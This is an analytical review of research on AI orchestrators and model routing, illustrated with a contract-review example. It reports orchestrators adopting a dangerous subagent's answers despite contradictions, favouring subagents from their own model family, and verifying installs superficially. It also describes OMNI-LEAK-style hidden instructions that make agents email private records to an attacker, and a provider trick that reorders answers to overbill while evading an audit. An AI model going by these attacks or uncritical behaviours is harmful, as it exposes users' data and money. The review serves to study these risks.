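*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on orchestrators so far. Its benchmark, TrustFork, tests which subagents an orchestrator trusts when one of them is dangerous. Each task has an orchestrator and four subagents. Three serve the user, while the fourth secretly aims to ignore risks, carry out an attack or gain as much control over the work as it can. The orchestrator can't open or change any files itself, so every change to the computer goes through a subagent it has authorised.

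In one task, the user wants to free disk space with an installed cleaning program. The program's script deletes every folder named "cache", whatever is in it. Other tasks involve web pages with hidden instructions, false entries in an agent's memory, and installations that become dangerous only after several steps.

There are 30 such scenarios, each in 63 versions, which makes 1,890 tasks. The versions combine the three secret goals with seven ways of labelling the subagents and three rules about how many of them the orchestrator must consult. Mao and colleagues ran the tasks on 16 systems, each pairing one of eight orchestrator models (from OpenAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax) with one of three harnesses (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi). Of 30,240 attempts, 27,826 were valid, meaning the orchestrator consulted as many subagents as the task required.

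The main measure is the captured authority rate. Among runs in which another subagent has contradicted the risky answer, it is the share in which the orchestrator still adopts that answer or lets it govern an action. The average was 72.0%, with a range from 48.0% for MiniMax-M3 in OpenClaw to 100.0% for Kimi-K2.6 in OpenCode. Only two of the 16 systems had a rate below 50%.

The 72% average covers only cases in which a risky subagent was contradicted, so it is not the overall rate at which orchestrators follow dangerous advice. Mao and colleagues counted only 760 runs, less than 3% of the valid ones, in which a risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. Orchestrators usually received no contradicting evidence. When they could choose how many subagents to consult, they received no evidence against any answer in 73.2% of tasks. The average also gives every system equal weight,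 regardless of how many contradictions it encountered.

"Adopting" an answer can also be fairly harmless. In one run, a user wanted to copy a collection of code from an outside source. The risky subagent recommended going ahead, and the orchestrator treated its answer as the main one. But the orchestrator then refused to copy anything and asked the user for an address it could verify. A run like this can count as a failure under the definition of captured authority, even though the orchestrator acted as a careful person would have.

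An AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored the runs. To check it, two experts rescored 96 of them and a third settled their disagreements. The AI judge agreed with the experts about captured authority in 89 of the 96 runs (92.7%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.72. Judging by these two figures, captured authority occurred in only about 15 of the 96 runs, so seven disagreements are quite a lot. The judge seems reliable enough to establish that orchestrators often ignore contradictions, but small differences between systems may not mean much.

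### Safe endings and bad decisions

In the OpenCode harness, the two Kimi models did the least harm and had the highest captured authority rates, 92.0% and 100.0%. GPT-5.6-Sol had the lowest rate, 48.6%, but did more harm than either Kimi model.

One explanation is luck. In one task, the user wanted explanatory notes added to an old program. The first subagent wrote them and adequately checked the result without running the program. The orchestrator then asked the risky subagent to verify the work, and that subagent ran the untrusted program. The program was harmless, so nothing bad happened, but the orchestrator treated the more dangerous check as the better one and would presumably have done the same with a malicious program. Someone who looked only at the final files would have seen little wrong.

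The other explanation is that the two measures cover different runs. The harm score averages over all valid runs, while the captured authority rate covers only those with a contradiction. A model could therefore avoid harm in most runs and still handle the few contradictions it meets badly. The harm score is also an average of graded outcomes, not a percentage of harmful runs. A run scores 0 if an agent blocked the danger, 20 if the agents avoided it without blocking it, and 40 if one of them attempted something dangerous but luck prevented harm. The Kimi models' scores of 12.6 and 13.6 and GPT-5.6-Sol's 20.5 are all near the safe end of the scale.

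So individual runs like the one with the old program show that bad decisions can go undetected when harm is low, but the comparison between models doesn't establish this. These decisions matter because mistakes were hard to undo. In 96.1% of cases where an agent completed a dangerous action, the damage remained at the end of the run.

### What a label changes

A subagent's displayed identity is the label the orchestrator sees for its model. In some TrustFork tasks, the label names the model. In others, it gives only the model's tier (an expensive "frontier" model or a cheaper "efficient" one) or whether the model belongs to the same family as the orchestrator. Mao and colleagues could give a subagent a false label without changing its model.

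The table shows what happened to the risky subagent in the eight OpenCode systems when the family labels were true and when they were reversed.

| Share of tasks in which... | True labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| the orchestrator obtained the risky answer | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| the risky subagent received work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| the orchestrator adopted its answer | 55.4% | 70.4% |
| its answer became the main one | 23.8% | 31.7% |
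| its answer governed an action | 18.1% | 25.3% |

Mao and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the rate nearly triples, but that row doesn't fit the others. An orchestrator can hardly adopt an answer in 55.4% of tasks if it obtained the answer in only 25.9%, so the rows must be based on different definitions or sets of tasks. The rates in the other four rows rise by 7 to 15 percentage points, which is probably a better guide to the size of the effect.

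Even those increases may be partly due to which models were playing the subagents, rather than to the labels alone. Each version of a task uses only one set of four models, and in Mao and colleagues' side-by-side examples, the models change along with the label.

Other labels had similar effects, however. Swapping two subagents' model names raised the share of tasks in which the risky one received work from 64.2% to 79.1%. Reversing the tiers raised the share in which the orchestrator consulted the risky subagent first from 12.3% to 33.9%, though the share in which that subagent's answer governed an action rose only from 14.6% to 18.5%. Hiding the labels helped more consistently than the other two defences that Mao and colleagues tried. Differences between the models are unlikely to explain all of these results.

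A false label could affect U even if nobody attacked her. If O's developer replaced the model behind subagent B with a cheaper one and forgot to update the label, O would keep giving B the hardest legal questions.

### Favouring the family

Orchestrators gave more work to subagents from their own model family. When the four subagents came from four different families, the one from the orchestrator's family received about 20 percentage points more than an equal share, or nearly half the work if an equal share is 25%. The excess was 21.4 points when the subagents were from the orchestrator's tier and 19.7 points when they were from the other tier.

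The quality of one company's models can't easily explain this, because each family supplied the orchestrator in turn. In the contract review, O might therefore favor a subagent from its own maker even if no one designed it to. If the maker charges for each subagent's work, it would earn money from this preference.

When a subagent contradicted the risky answer, the correction also seemed to work less well if the subagent came from the orchestrator's own model family. The orchestrator still preferred the risky answer in 24.0% of tasks after a same-family correction, compared with 3.3% after a correction from another family. But it had consulted the risky subagent first in 61.2% of the tasks with same-family corrections and 23.6% of the others, so it may already have been more committed to the risky answer.

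### What the harness delivers

The harness also affected what the orchestrator knew when it made its decisions. The table gives averages over all the systems in each harness.

| Share of tasks in which... | OpenCode | Pi | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| the orchestrator could see a safer answer | 65.6% | 51.3% | 20.0% |
| an independent check finished before the action | 46.8% | 37.0% | 19.0% |
| the risk spread to the final result | 26.4% | 29.4% | 34.1% |
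| the risky answer governed an action | 19.7% | 20.7% | 22.2% |

One of the OpenClaw runs shows how a subagent's safer answer can fail to reach the orchestrator. The user wanted to install an internet address checker that contained malicious code. The orchestrator, GLM-4.7, told one subagent to inspect the tool and another to install it. The first subagent reached a usage limit, and its findings never arrived. The second installed the tool anyway, and the orchestrator then checked only that the files existed, not what was in them.

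The harness doesn't choose what to deliver, but that doesn't help U if the warning gets lost. O might then report in good faith that nobody had found a problem. Neither U nor O would have reason to doubt this unless the harness marked the inspection as unfinished and O mentioned it in its report.

The differences between harnesses are probably smaller than the table suggests, because the harnesses ran different models. OpenCode ran all eight orchestrators, OpenClaw only those from Z.ai and MiniMax, and Pi only those from OpenAI and MiniMax. Within OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 could see a safer answer in 61.0% of tasks, but MiniMax-M2.5 could in only 7.0%. The last row of the table hardly changes, so seeing more safe answers did little to stop risky ones from governing actions.

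MiniMax's two models ran in all three harnesses, which allows a fairer comparison. MiniMax-M3's captured authority rate was 77.7% in OpenCode, 65.3% in Pi and 48.0% in OpenClaw. The order was reversed for MiniMax-M2.5, at 76.0%, 83.1% and 90.9% respectively, so no harness was better for both models. The rate also excludes runs in which no contradiction arrived, so a harness that loses warnings could look better than one that delivers them.

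### What a misled orchestrator exposes

In TrustFork, the dangerous agent is always a subagent and the orchestrator has no goal against the user, so it tests how easily someone can mislead an orchestrator. *The Show-Up Attack* (2026) describes a more direct method, in which a malicious subagent tries to get involved in work outside its assigned role, for example by claiming to coordinate the user's tasks. In one variant, it also persuades honest subagents to support the claim, so that their support seems independent. When the orchestrator later gives one of these honest subagents a task outside the malicious subagent's role, the honest subagent may recommend involving the malicious one before going ahead.

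*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) studied how an attacker could get private data through a company's orchestrator. The orchestrator had two subagents, one that searched a staff database and one that sent emails. Ordinary users could not see the private part of the database, even through the database agent, so an attacker without access hid an instruction in the public part. When an employee with access asked an innocent question, the database agent could come across the instruction, fetch private records and get the orchestrator to have the email agent send them to the attacker.

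The access controls worked as designed, since the employee was authorized to see the records. The database agent could not send emails and the email agent could not read the database, so only the orchestrator could combine these abilities. In the contract review, A may read U's confidential files and D may contact the supplier. Neither permission is dangerous by itself, but if someone misleads O, it can pass what A has read to D.

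Four of the five models that Naik and colleagues tested leaked data in this arrangement. With GPT-4.1-mini, the attacker needed an average of four to nine questions from employees, depending on the size of the database and what the attacker knew about it. With o4-mini, the attack worked only on the smallest database, and only about once in 500 questions. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked anything by email. These models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Even a low rate can be serious in a large organisation. If 100 employees each ask one question a day, an attack that works once in 500 questions will succeed about every five days.

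Leaks occurred even when the orchestrator was a strong model. When Claude Sonnet 4 directed subagents that ran on GPT-4.1-mini, the attack succeeded about once in 6 to 16 questions. The database agent paraphrased the hidden instruction, and the paraphrase no longer looked suspicious. When GPT-4.1-mini directed subagents that ran on Claude Sonnet 4, the attack took at least 84 questions on average and often never worked. An orchestrator that sees only its subagents' summaries depends on them to detect an attack.

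Naik and colleagues also ran an attack with and without an orchestrator between the user and the database agent. There was no email agent in this test, so the attacker tried to get private data copied into the public part of the database. Adding the orchestrator made the attack easier against GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 at every database size, made it harder against Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had no consistent effect on o4-mini. Claude Sonnet 4, the most resistant model, never leaked data without the orchestrator, but with it leaked data about once in 78 questions on the smallest database. This is some evidence that an orchestrator can create a weakness as well as inherit one, though Claude Sonnet 4's leaks were rare and the effect varied between models.

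### Is the orchestrator a single point of failure?

In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) compared teams with and without an orchestrator under six kinds of attack. Their benchmark has 300 tasks with an attack and 100 without, in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. They warn that an orchestrator introduces a single point of failure, which is a reasonable inference from the design of such teams. Their experiments don't test this, because the compromised agents appear to have been specialists rather than the orchestrator.

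The measured results are more favourable to orchestrators. When an attacker hid instructions in the material that agents read, the attack succeeded 27.4% of the time in teams with an orchestrator and 56.4% in teams whose agents took turns in a fixed order, with both kinds of team built on the same software framework, AutoGen. The orchestrator gave no such protection when the attacker put the instruction in the user's own request, and about four in five attacks succeeded in both kinds of team. A plausible reason is that an orchestrator has its own plan and can disregard an odd line in a document, but treats the user's request as its task.

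In a second framework, CrewAI, average safety scores were almost the same with an orchestrator (37.09%) as without one (35.98%), although six of the seven models scored higher with an orchestrator. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which often refused and scored far higher than the others. All the models are now old.

An older experiment, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), did corrupt the agent at the top, which was the planner in a team that solved mathematics problems. Planting errors in the agent that worked out the solutions reduced accuracy from 28% to 20%. Corrupting the critic as well reduced it to 14%, and corrupting the planner instead of the critic reduced it to 12%. The gap was much larger with another way of making agents faulty, which reduced accuracy to 14% with a faulty critic and 2% with a faulty planner. *Evil Geniuses* (2023)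 similarly found that an attacked agent had more influence the higher it stood in the hierarchy.

In the same 2024 experiments, however, a team with one leader and three workers spread errors less than a team in which everyone exchanged answers. A central agent therefore seems to protect the team from faulty workers but make it more vulnerable to the central agent's own faults. Which effect matters more for U depends on where faults are likely to start. If her subagents read documents from strangers all day and O reads only their reports, most attacks will reach the subagents first.

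### Does it matter whether the agents can see their leader?

In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) tested whether an orchestrator behaves differently when the other agents don't know it exists. The study consists of 365 runs, each with five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. Some teams had a leader that everyone knew about, some had no leader, and others had a hidden orchestrator whose summaries reached the workers as a notice that team policy had been updated. About half the teams also received long ethical instructions.

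In the first part, the agents played people living together in a facility whose management system made increasingly cruel demands and finally told them to choose someone to send out into the cold. Each agent had a name and a personality, and could speak publicly, whisper to another agent or write a private monologue. The table shows the results for teams with the long ethical instructions.

| Agent | Private monologue as a share of actions | Words spoken in public |
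|---|---|---|
| Visible leader | 21.5% | 1,433 |
| Workers under a visible leader | 5.4% | 1,238 |
| Hidden orchestrator | 43.7% | 981 |
| Workers under a hidden orchestrator | 11.2% | 1,143 |
| Members of a team without a leader | 6.1% | 1,336 |

Fukui describes the hidden orchestrator's behaviour as dissociation. A team's "dissociation index" rises with the share of private monologue and the number of words about protection, and falls with the number about sex, each measured relative to the average team. The index was about one standard deviation higher with a hidden orchestrator than with a visible leader, which is a large difference.

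But the hidden orchestrator's instructions included the sentence "Your statements are not directly visible to members." An agent given that instruction has little reason to speak in public. This could explain both its silence and its monologues without any inner conflict. It could also explain much of the rise in the team's index, since the figures in the table show that the orchestrator alone accounts for about half of the increase in private monologue between the two kinds of team. Words about protection were slightly less common with a hidden orchestrator, so they can't have raised the index.

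The workers did not know about the orchestrator but still wrote more private monologue than members of teams without a leader. This result is harder to dismiss, but the workers also received unexplained policy notices during a frightening scenario, which may have contributed. A team that received such notices without an orchestrator would have been a useful comparison. It is also unclear what the extra monologue means, and Fukui acknowledges that nobody has systematically checked whether the keyword measures capture what they are supposed to.

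In the second part, the teams reviewed a software specification with three planted faults: a contradiction, a security hole and a privacy setting that was hard to find. Every team found at least one, whether it had a visible leader, a hidden one or none. Fukui concludes that tests of behaviour miss the internal distortion. The scoring was too generous to support this. It searched for keywords, and all 60 reviews of a faultless specification also contained at least one. The teams probably did find the faults, since they used words related to the contradiction and the security hole several times as often when these were present. But a test that nearly every team passes can't show whether a hidden orchestrator makes the work worse.

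The two parts also used different tasks, so the study never measured dissociation and mistakes in the same work. Fukui registered the hypotheses after collecting the data for the first part but before analysing any of it, and they did not include the comparison between the orchestrator and its workers. The experiment found no harm to the work, but it did not give the orchestrator a conflicting goal or expose it to an attacker. The results are at most a reason to look more closely at what the other agents are told about an orchestrator, which is easy to change.

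### An orchestrator with its own goal

None of these experiments gave the orchestrator a goal of its own that conflicted with the user's. A search of research preprints found no experiment that did, although it may have missed some. The closest work concerns other members of the team. *Who's the Mole?* (2025) studied malicious agents that hide their intentions, in teams with and without a central agent. In its example, a user asks for the solution to a coding problem, and a malicious agent steers the discussion towards a different part of the work. In a side test, Shen and colleagues told some agents to ignore ethics, and ethics scores fell as the share of these agents rose. They did not test giving the instructions to a manager alone.

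The results for faulty planners are a poor substitute for tests of orchestrators that mislead deliberately. Errors planted in a planner make the final answer wrong, and anyone who checks the mathematics will notice. An orchestrator trying to get U to sign would have no reason to make most of its report wrong. It could get the law right, compare the prices correctly and leave out one clause, and it would still score highly on a test of overall accuracy.

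## Who gains when AI requests are routed?

Researchers have hardly tested orchestrators with goals of their own, but the companies that supply AI already have financial goals. When U asks O to review a contract, her request may pass through a reseller, a router and a developer's servers before it reaches a model. Someone at each stage could save or earn money at her expense, and O's report wouldn't show it.

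The evidence about who gains from routing varies a lot in strength. A company that would gain from a practice has an incentive to adopt it. If researchers show that the practice would work, it is a demonstrated possibility. It counts as an observed practice only if someone has measured it in a real service or the company has described it, and even then the company's motive may be innocent.

| Who could gain | How | How far the evidence goes |
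|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Uses a cheaper model for the same fee, or slows a model down | Incentive |
| Model developer | Bills for computation nobody needed | Demonstrated possibility |
| Model developer | Keeps its model's answers or abilities from rivals | Announced by one developer, with a disputed motive |
| Model developer | Has an assistant that favours its own products | Incentive, plus observed favouritism in word tests |
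| Router operator | Keeps records of requests that rivals lack | Incentive |
| Reseller | Sells another model under a better one's name | Observed mismatches, intent unproven |
| Seller of a product | Pays for an assistant's recommendation | Incentive |

### A cheaper model for the same fee

A router that picks a cheap model saves its operator money, but the effect on the user depends on how often that model fails and how the user responds. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) treats this as a game between a provider and a user who pays a fixed subscription. The provider has a standard model and a reasoning model, which is slower and more expensive but succeeds more often. Mahmood's example is OpenAI's GPT-5, which routes requests between two such models.

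The provider moves first, choosing which model gets the task and, if it starts with the standard model, how often it will pass a failed task on to the reasoning model. The user knows this policy and decides whether to ask again after a failure or give up. Each attempt uses the provider's computation and the user's time. A success ends the game. If the user gives up, the provider incurs a penalty, because a disappointed user may cancel her subscription.

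Suppose U wants the service to rewrite a clause, which would take her ten minutes by hand. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 25% | 80% |
| Provider's cost per attempt | 1 cent | 4 cents |
| U's time per attempt | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| Provider's average cost until success | 4 cents | 5 cents |
| U's average time until success | 4 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

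U will keep asking whichever model she gets. Even with the standard model, asking takes her one minute and has a 25% chance of saving her ten, an expected saving of 2.5 minutes. Because she never gives up, the penalty doesn't protect her, and the provider chooses the standard model, which saves it a cent and leaves her a minute and a half worse off.

Mahmood proves that when the user would keep trying with either model, the provider should choose the one with the lower cost per success. This choice suits the user only if that model also takes her less time per success. For example, if each attempt with the reasoning model took 3.5 minutes, U would also prefer the standard model.

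Now suppose U could write the clause herself in three minutes. An attempt with the standard model is no longer worth her time, so she would give up after one failure unless she had a good chance of reaching the reasoning model. If her giving up costs the provider more than about 4.7 cents, its best policy is to start with the standard model and send one failed request in three to the reasoning model, which is just enough to make asking again worth her while. On average she loses 15 seconds compared with writing the clause herself, whereas the reasoning model would have saved her 30.

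The provider may not keep its saving as rent. If several providers compete, they may have to pass it on through lower subscription fees, and U might happily accept a slower answer for a smaller bill. Mahmood's game has only one provider and doesn't include the fee.

### When slowing a model down pays

A provider can also gain by making its models slower. In the ten-minute example, each time the standard model fails, the provider can expect to spend another 4 cents before U gets her clause. If losing her would cost the provider less than that, it is better off if she gives up.

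The provider can make the user, U, give up by stretching each attempt to three minutes. Another attempt would have a 25% chance of saving her ten minutes, an average of 2.5 minutes, so she stops after the first failure. If each abandoned task costs the provider 2 cents, it spends 1 cent on the attempt and loses an average of 1.5 cents from the 75% chance that she leaves. That totals 2.5 cents, compared with an average of 4 cents if she kept trying until an attempt succeeded. U's chance of getting her clause drops from near certainty to 25%.

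A penalty of 2 cents would be realistic if a subscriber were worth $200 in future revenue and one abandoned task in 10,000 led to a cancellation. Slowing the model would no longer be profitable if more than one abandoned task in 5,000 did. In general, Mahmood shows that slowing the model is profitable as long as the penalty is no larger than the lower of the two models' costs per success. Mahmood calls the slowdown a hidden price increase and suggests letting users choose their own model as one way to prevent it.

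The game probably exaggerates the danger. U always makes the first attempt, even when she should expect it to waste half a minute, while a real user would soon stop asking. She also knows the provider's policy exactly, and each attempt is as likely to succeed as the last, although a good follow-up question should improve the odds. But real users often can't see how a provider routes their requests, so they may not realise that a different model would have served them better. The result establishes an incentive to slow models under certain conditions, but it isn't evidence that any provider does so for this reason, and a slow answer may just mean heavy traffic.

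### Billing for reasoning that nobody needed

If U pays by the token instead, a provider that charges more than its costs earns money from extra attempts. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows how such a provider could bill for unnecessary attempts. Self-consistency is a common way of making answers more reliable. The model works through a question several times, and the provider returns the most common answer. The user pays for each run, or reasoning path. A stopping rule determines when one answer is far enough ahead to stop.

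Qiu and colleagues found a way around the obvious safeguard of making the provider announce its stopping rule and show the user every answer in order so that she could check whether it stopped in time.

Suppose the rule is to stop once any answer has appeared twice, and U asks whether a liability clause is harmless. The first two paths both return "harmless", so an honest provider stops and bills her for two. A dishonest provider runs a third path, which returns "dangerous", and a fourth, which returns "unclear", and inserts each new answer just before the last one in the list. U sees harmless, dangerous, unclear, harmless. No answer appears twice until the end, so the provider seems to have followed the rule, and she pays for four paths. The provider keeps adding answers this way until a new one matches the last answer or would trigger the rule too early. It then discards that new answer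 and stops.

The model produced every answer on the list and only their order is false, so U would find nothing wrong with any individual answer.

Qiu and colleagues consider an auditor who knows the trick and how often the model gives each answer. The auditor compares how likely the list is if the provider cheated with how likely it is if the provider was honest. U's list could have started in three ways, as an honest list of two, three or four answers. If the model answers "harmless" 60% of the time, cheating makes the list 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 times as likely. An auditor who wants to accuse at most 10% of honest providers can flag a list when this ratio reaches 10. But the provider can calculate the ratio too, and stop before it gets that high.

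The simulations of the trick used small models from the Llama and Qwen families, including one trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The table shows the number of extra paths per question for Qwen2.5-7B under a stopping rule requiring about 95% confidence.

| Questions | Average | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 18.2 | 0 | 7 |
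| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 82.0 | 3 | 56 |

In every row, the average is higher than the 90th percentile, so most of the extra paths came from a few questions. These are mostly questions on which the model's votes are split between two answers, since each additional vote for the runner-up delays the stopping point. Some questions produced hundreds or thousands of extra paths. A user might well notice the resulting bill, and a spending limit would prevent it. The provider has little to exploit when a model is confident. For example, the model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 added an average of only one path on the science questions.

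The result assumes that the user pays for each path, that the provider has committed to a rule that depends only on how often each answer appears, and that the auditor sees a single list. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who combined evidence from many questions would have a better chance of catching the provider. The threshold of 10 guarantees the limit on false accusations but may be higher than necessary, so an auditor who could calculate the exact threshold might catch more cheating. "No audit can reliably tell" is therefore too strong as a general claim, though a single list may well give an auditor too little evidence.

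Qiu and colleagues show that this is possible but don't claim that any provider does it. A provider that wanted to overcharge today would seldom need such a complicated trick, because users usually can't check whether the computation they paid for was necessary.

### Resellers and the models they name

There is better evidence that some resellers don't deliver the model they advertise. OpenAI, Google and other developers sell access through APIs, the interfaces that programs use to send requests to a model. Customers who can't afford these APIs, or who live in countries where the developers don't sell them, may turn to resellers that promise access to a named model but don't document where they send the requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs.

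Zhang and colleagues found 17 services that resell access to AI models in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested three popular ones by buying access to eight models from each and comparing the answers with those from the models' own developers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly. The versions that the three resellers sold under the same name answered about 37% correctly.

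A lower score doesn't show which model produced the answers, so Zhang and colleagues also used fingerprinting, which compares a model's replies to carefully chosen questions with those of known models. Of the 24 combinations of reseller and model, 11 failed this test, and three more gave replies that differed substantially from the official model's.

Some of the failures matched a specific other model, which is good but not conclusive evidence of substitution, because fingerprinting is probabilistic. A match doesn't show who switched the models or why, and a reseller may itself have bought access from someone who lied about the model. The study also didn't measure what the resellers paid for computation, so it can't show how much they gained. If they charged far less than the official price, some of the saving went to their customers.

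The results also don't apply to every reseller. Zhang and colleagues chose the three services partly for their popularity, and they excluded companies that disclose where they send requests, such as OpenRouter. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had closed by the time of writing, so these resellers face an unusually small penalty, in Mahmood's terms, for disappointing a customer.

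Substitution could mislead O as well as U. If O's developer unknowingly buys subagent B's model from such a reseller, B's displayed identity will be false, like some of the labels in TrustFork.

### Recommendations that favour someone

An assistant might also favour its maker's products. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) makes this seem plausible. In its word-association tests, models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives instead of those of competitors. Similarly, orchestrators in TrustFork gave more work to subagents from their own model family.

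But a model that associates its maker's name with "excellent" might still recommend a rival's cheaper product when it is given both prices. The association may also have a cause unrelated to profit. Models rate their own writing more highly than other models' writing, and one explanation is that they favor what is familiar.

Independent companies can benefit from similar tendencies without paying anything. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that assistants had strong, stable preferences among brands and institutions. It suggests that these preferences probably come from how often a brand appears in the training data and how much authority it has there, the associations models form between words, and users' reactions to earlier recommendations. A well-known supplier might therefore have an advantage in U's review just because people have written more about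 it.

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia et al., 2026) examined 1,536 responses to shopping questions. When ChatGPT recommended products, it expressed a preference in the first person 79% of the time. Google's Gemini did so 7% of the time, and the AI summaries in Google's search results 2%. A sentence beginning "If I had to buy just one" sounds like advice from a friend with no stake in the sale, which could make it valuable to an advertiser. OpenAI and Google are both moving to make money from their AI through advertising, so they have an incentive to sell such influence.

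None of these three studies shows that anybody did. In the shopping study, the recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a request. If a seller's product appeared in an answer after the seller started paying, that alone would not prove that the payment caused it. An auditor would have to ask the same question many times before and after the payment. The auditor would also have to test the chatbot that consumers use. The websites cited by ChatGPT and its API overlapped by only 12.0% on average, and those cited by Gemini and its API by 14.8%, so an auditor who tested only the API could easily miss an effect of advertising in the chatbot.

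Agents that make purchases give sellers another reason to pay for recommendations, because a recommendation can become a sale without the user comparing options. Meta's planned commission on Muse's transactions would create a similar incentive.

### What Anthropic told Claude Fable 5's users

A company can also route requests to a weaker model openly. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added classifiers, which are programs that check requests for certain topics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists the topics as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), and the development of frontier AI models. If a request about cybersecurity or biology triggered a classifier, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it.

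When this happened, Anthropic showed users a notice in the conversation and labeled the answer with the name of the model that wrote it, according to the company's explanation quoted by Constellation Research. Users could switch back to Fable 5 at any time, but until they did, the conversation stayed on Opus. Someone who missed the notice would therefore have got the weaker model for later, harmless questions too.

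Anthropic initially treated requests about developing frontier models differently. Fable 5 would still answer them, but less effectively. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic's listed methods, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, included changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity and retraining a small part of the model. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

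The user's position was similar to that of a reseller's customer, although this wasn't strictly routing because no other model took over. She chose a model by name and got less than its full ability, and nothing in the answer showed this. One important difference is that Anthropic had published the policy, though on one page of a 319-page document. A user who had read it knew that the company weakened some answers, but couldn't tell whether hers was one of them.

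Anthropic said it adopted the policy for safety, because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. Critics suspected a commercial motive. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic accused of 'secret sabotage' as Claude Fable 5 silently limits capabilities*, quotes Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic was allowing itself to use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. The policy could have served both purposes, so the advantage it gave Anthropic over its rivals doesn't show why Anthropic adopted it.

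The same applies to the classifier for distillation, which makes it harder for competitors to turn Claude's answers into training data. A router operator has a similar reason to keep its records of which model handles which request best.

Anthropic gave up the hidden version within two days. Willison quotes its apology, "We made the wrong tradeoff", and its promise that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. He also quotes Anthropic's explanation that it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one for weaknesses, so making it robust takes time. Anthropic could target an invisible one more narrowly and release the model sooner. If that is right, a company can have a non-financial reason for secrecy.

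Qiu and colleagues cite press coverage of this episode as a sign that reputation alone isn't enough to make AI companies transparent. The quick reversal suggests that reputational pressure can work well once people know what a company is doing, and here they knew because Anthropic had written it down. A company that weakened answers without disclosing it would face no such pressure until somebody measured the difference.

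Even visible routing can leave users worse off. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still blocking areas such as virology and toxicology. Many of the people the June version had sent to the weaker model were presumably asking ordinary questions, though they could at least see what had happened and complain.

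U might not get that chance if O made the request for her. Suppose D runs on Fable 5 and the supplier's security documents trigger the cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's service would report the fallback or refusal to the program that sent the request, not to U. Unless the harness or O passed this on, she would still believe that the stronger model had done the security check.

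## Do second routes and second orchestrators limit the gatekeeper?

U could find out which model had checked the supplier's security if she could reach D, or D's records, without going through O. Four designs would give her some alternative to O. She could have a direct line to the subagents, give the same job to a second orchestrator (P), give it to several orchestrators and let them vote, or use one orchestrator at a time and switch when another looks better.

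O makes six decisions: it divides the task, chooses subagents, writes their instructions, sets permissions where the developer allows it, judges the answers, and reports to U. The designs differ in how many of these decisions someone else also makes.

| Design | Decisions someone else also makes | A failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Direct line to the subagents | Judging and reporting, plus instructions if U writes her own questions | Nobody looked into whether the supplier is close to bankruptcy |
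| Second orchestrator that starts from U's request | All six, apart from permissions the developer has fixed | O and P both overlook the same clause |
| Several orchestrators that vote | The same, but the vote compares only their conclusions | One of them finds the clause and the others outvote it |
| Free choice between orchestrators | None on this contract | O's report looks fine, so U sees no reason to switch |

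P's usefulness depends on what it is given. If it receives only the four subagents' answers, it can repeat only the last two decisions. A backup that takes over O's plan repeats even less. *PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) describes a system in which an orchestrator can save its plan and progress with another agent, which continues if the orchestrator crashes. That agent would inherit O's division of the task, so it wouldn't ask about bankruptcy either.

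### More paths do not guarantee low prices

Free choice ought to limit what O's company can charge. In the small networks that Choi and colleagues tested, intermediaries kept little of the surplus when none of them was critical. In *Effect of network topology and node centrality on trading*, Cardoso, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2020) had groups of 26 people play the same game in larger networks. These networks also had no critical intermediary, but the intermediaries did much better.

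Each person had three links on average. The links were random in one network, while in the other, a "small-world" network, most links connected neighbours and a few were shortcuts. A deal was again worth 100 tokens and went through the cheapest path.

| | Random network | Small-world network |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of the cheapest path | 28 tokens | 77 tokens |
| Average price of each person on it | 5 tokens | 13 tokens |
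| Rounds in which the deal went ahead | 97% | 68% |

Nobody on the cheapest path charged much, but a typical path ran through five or six people. In the small-world network, their prices added up to more than the deal was worth in about a third of the rounds.

People who were on a larger share of all the paths neither charged more nor earned more. People on a larger share of the shortest paths earned more, but only because the cheapest path ran through them more often. So in the earlier example with P, U could have learned little about O's prices from O's criticality of 0.9.

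People raised their price if they had been on the cheapest path in the last round and lowered it if they hadn't. In Cardoso and colleagues' computer model of this rule, an intermediary adds 2.6 tokens to its price after a success and subtracts 1.2 after a failure.

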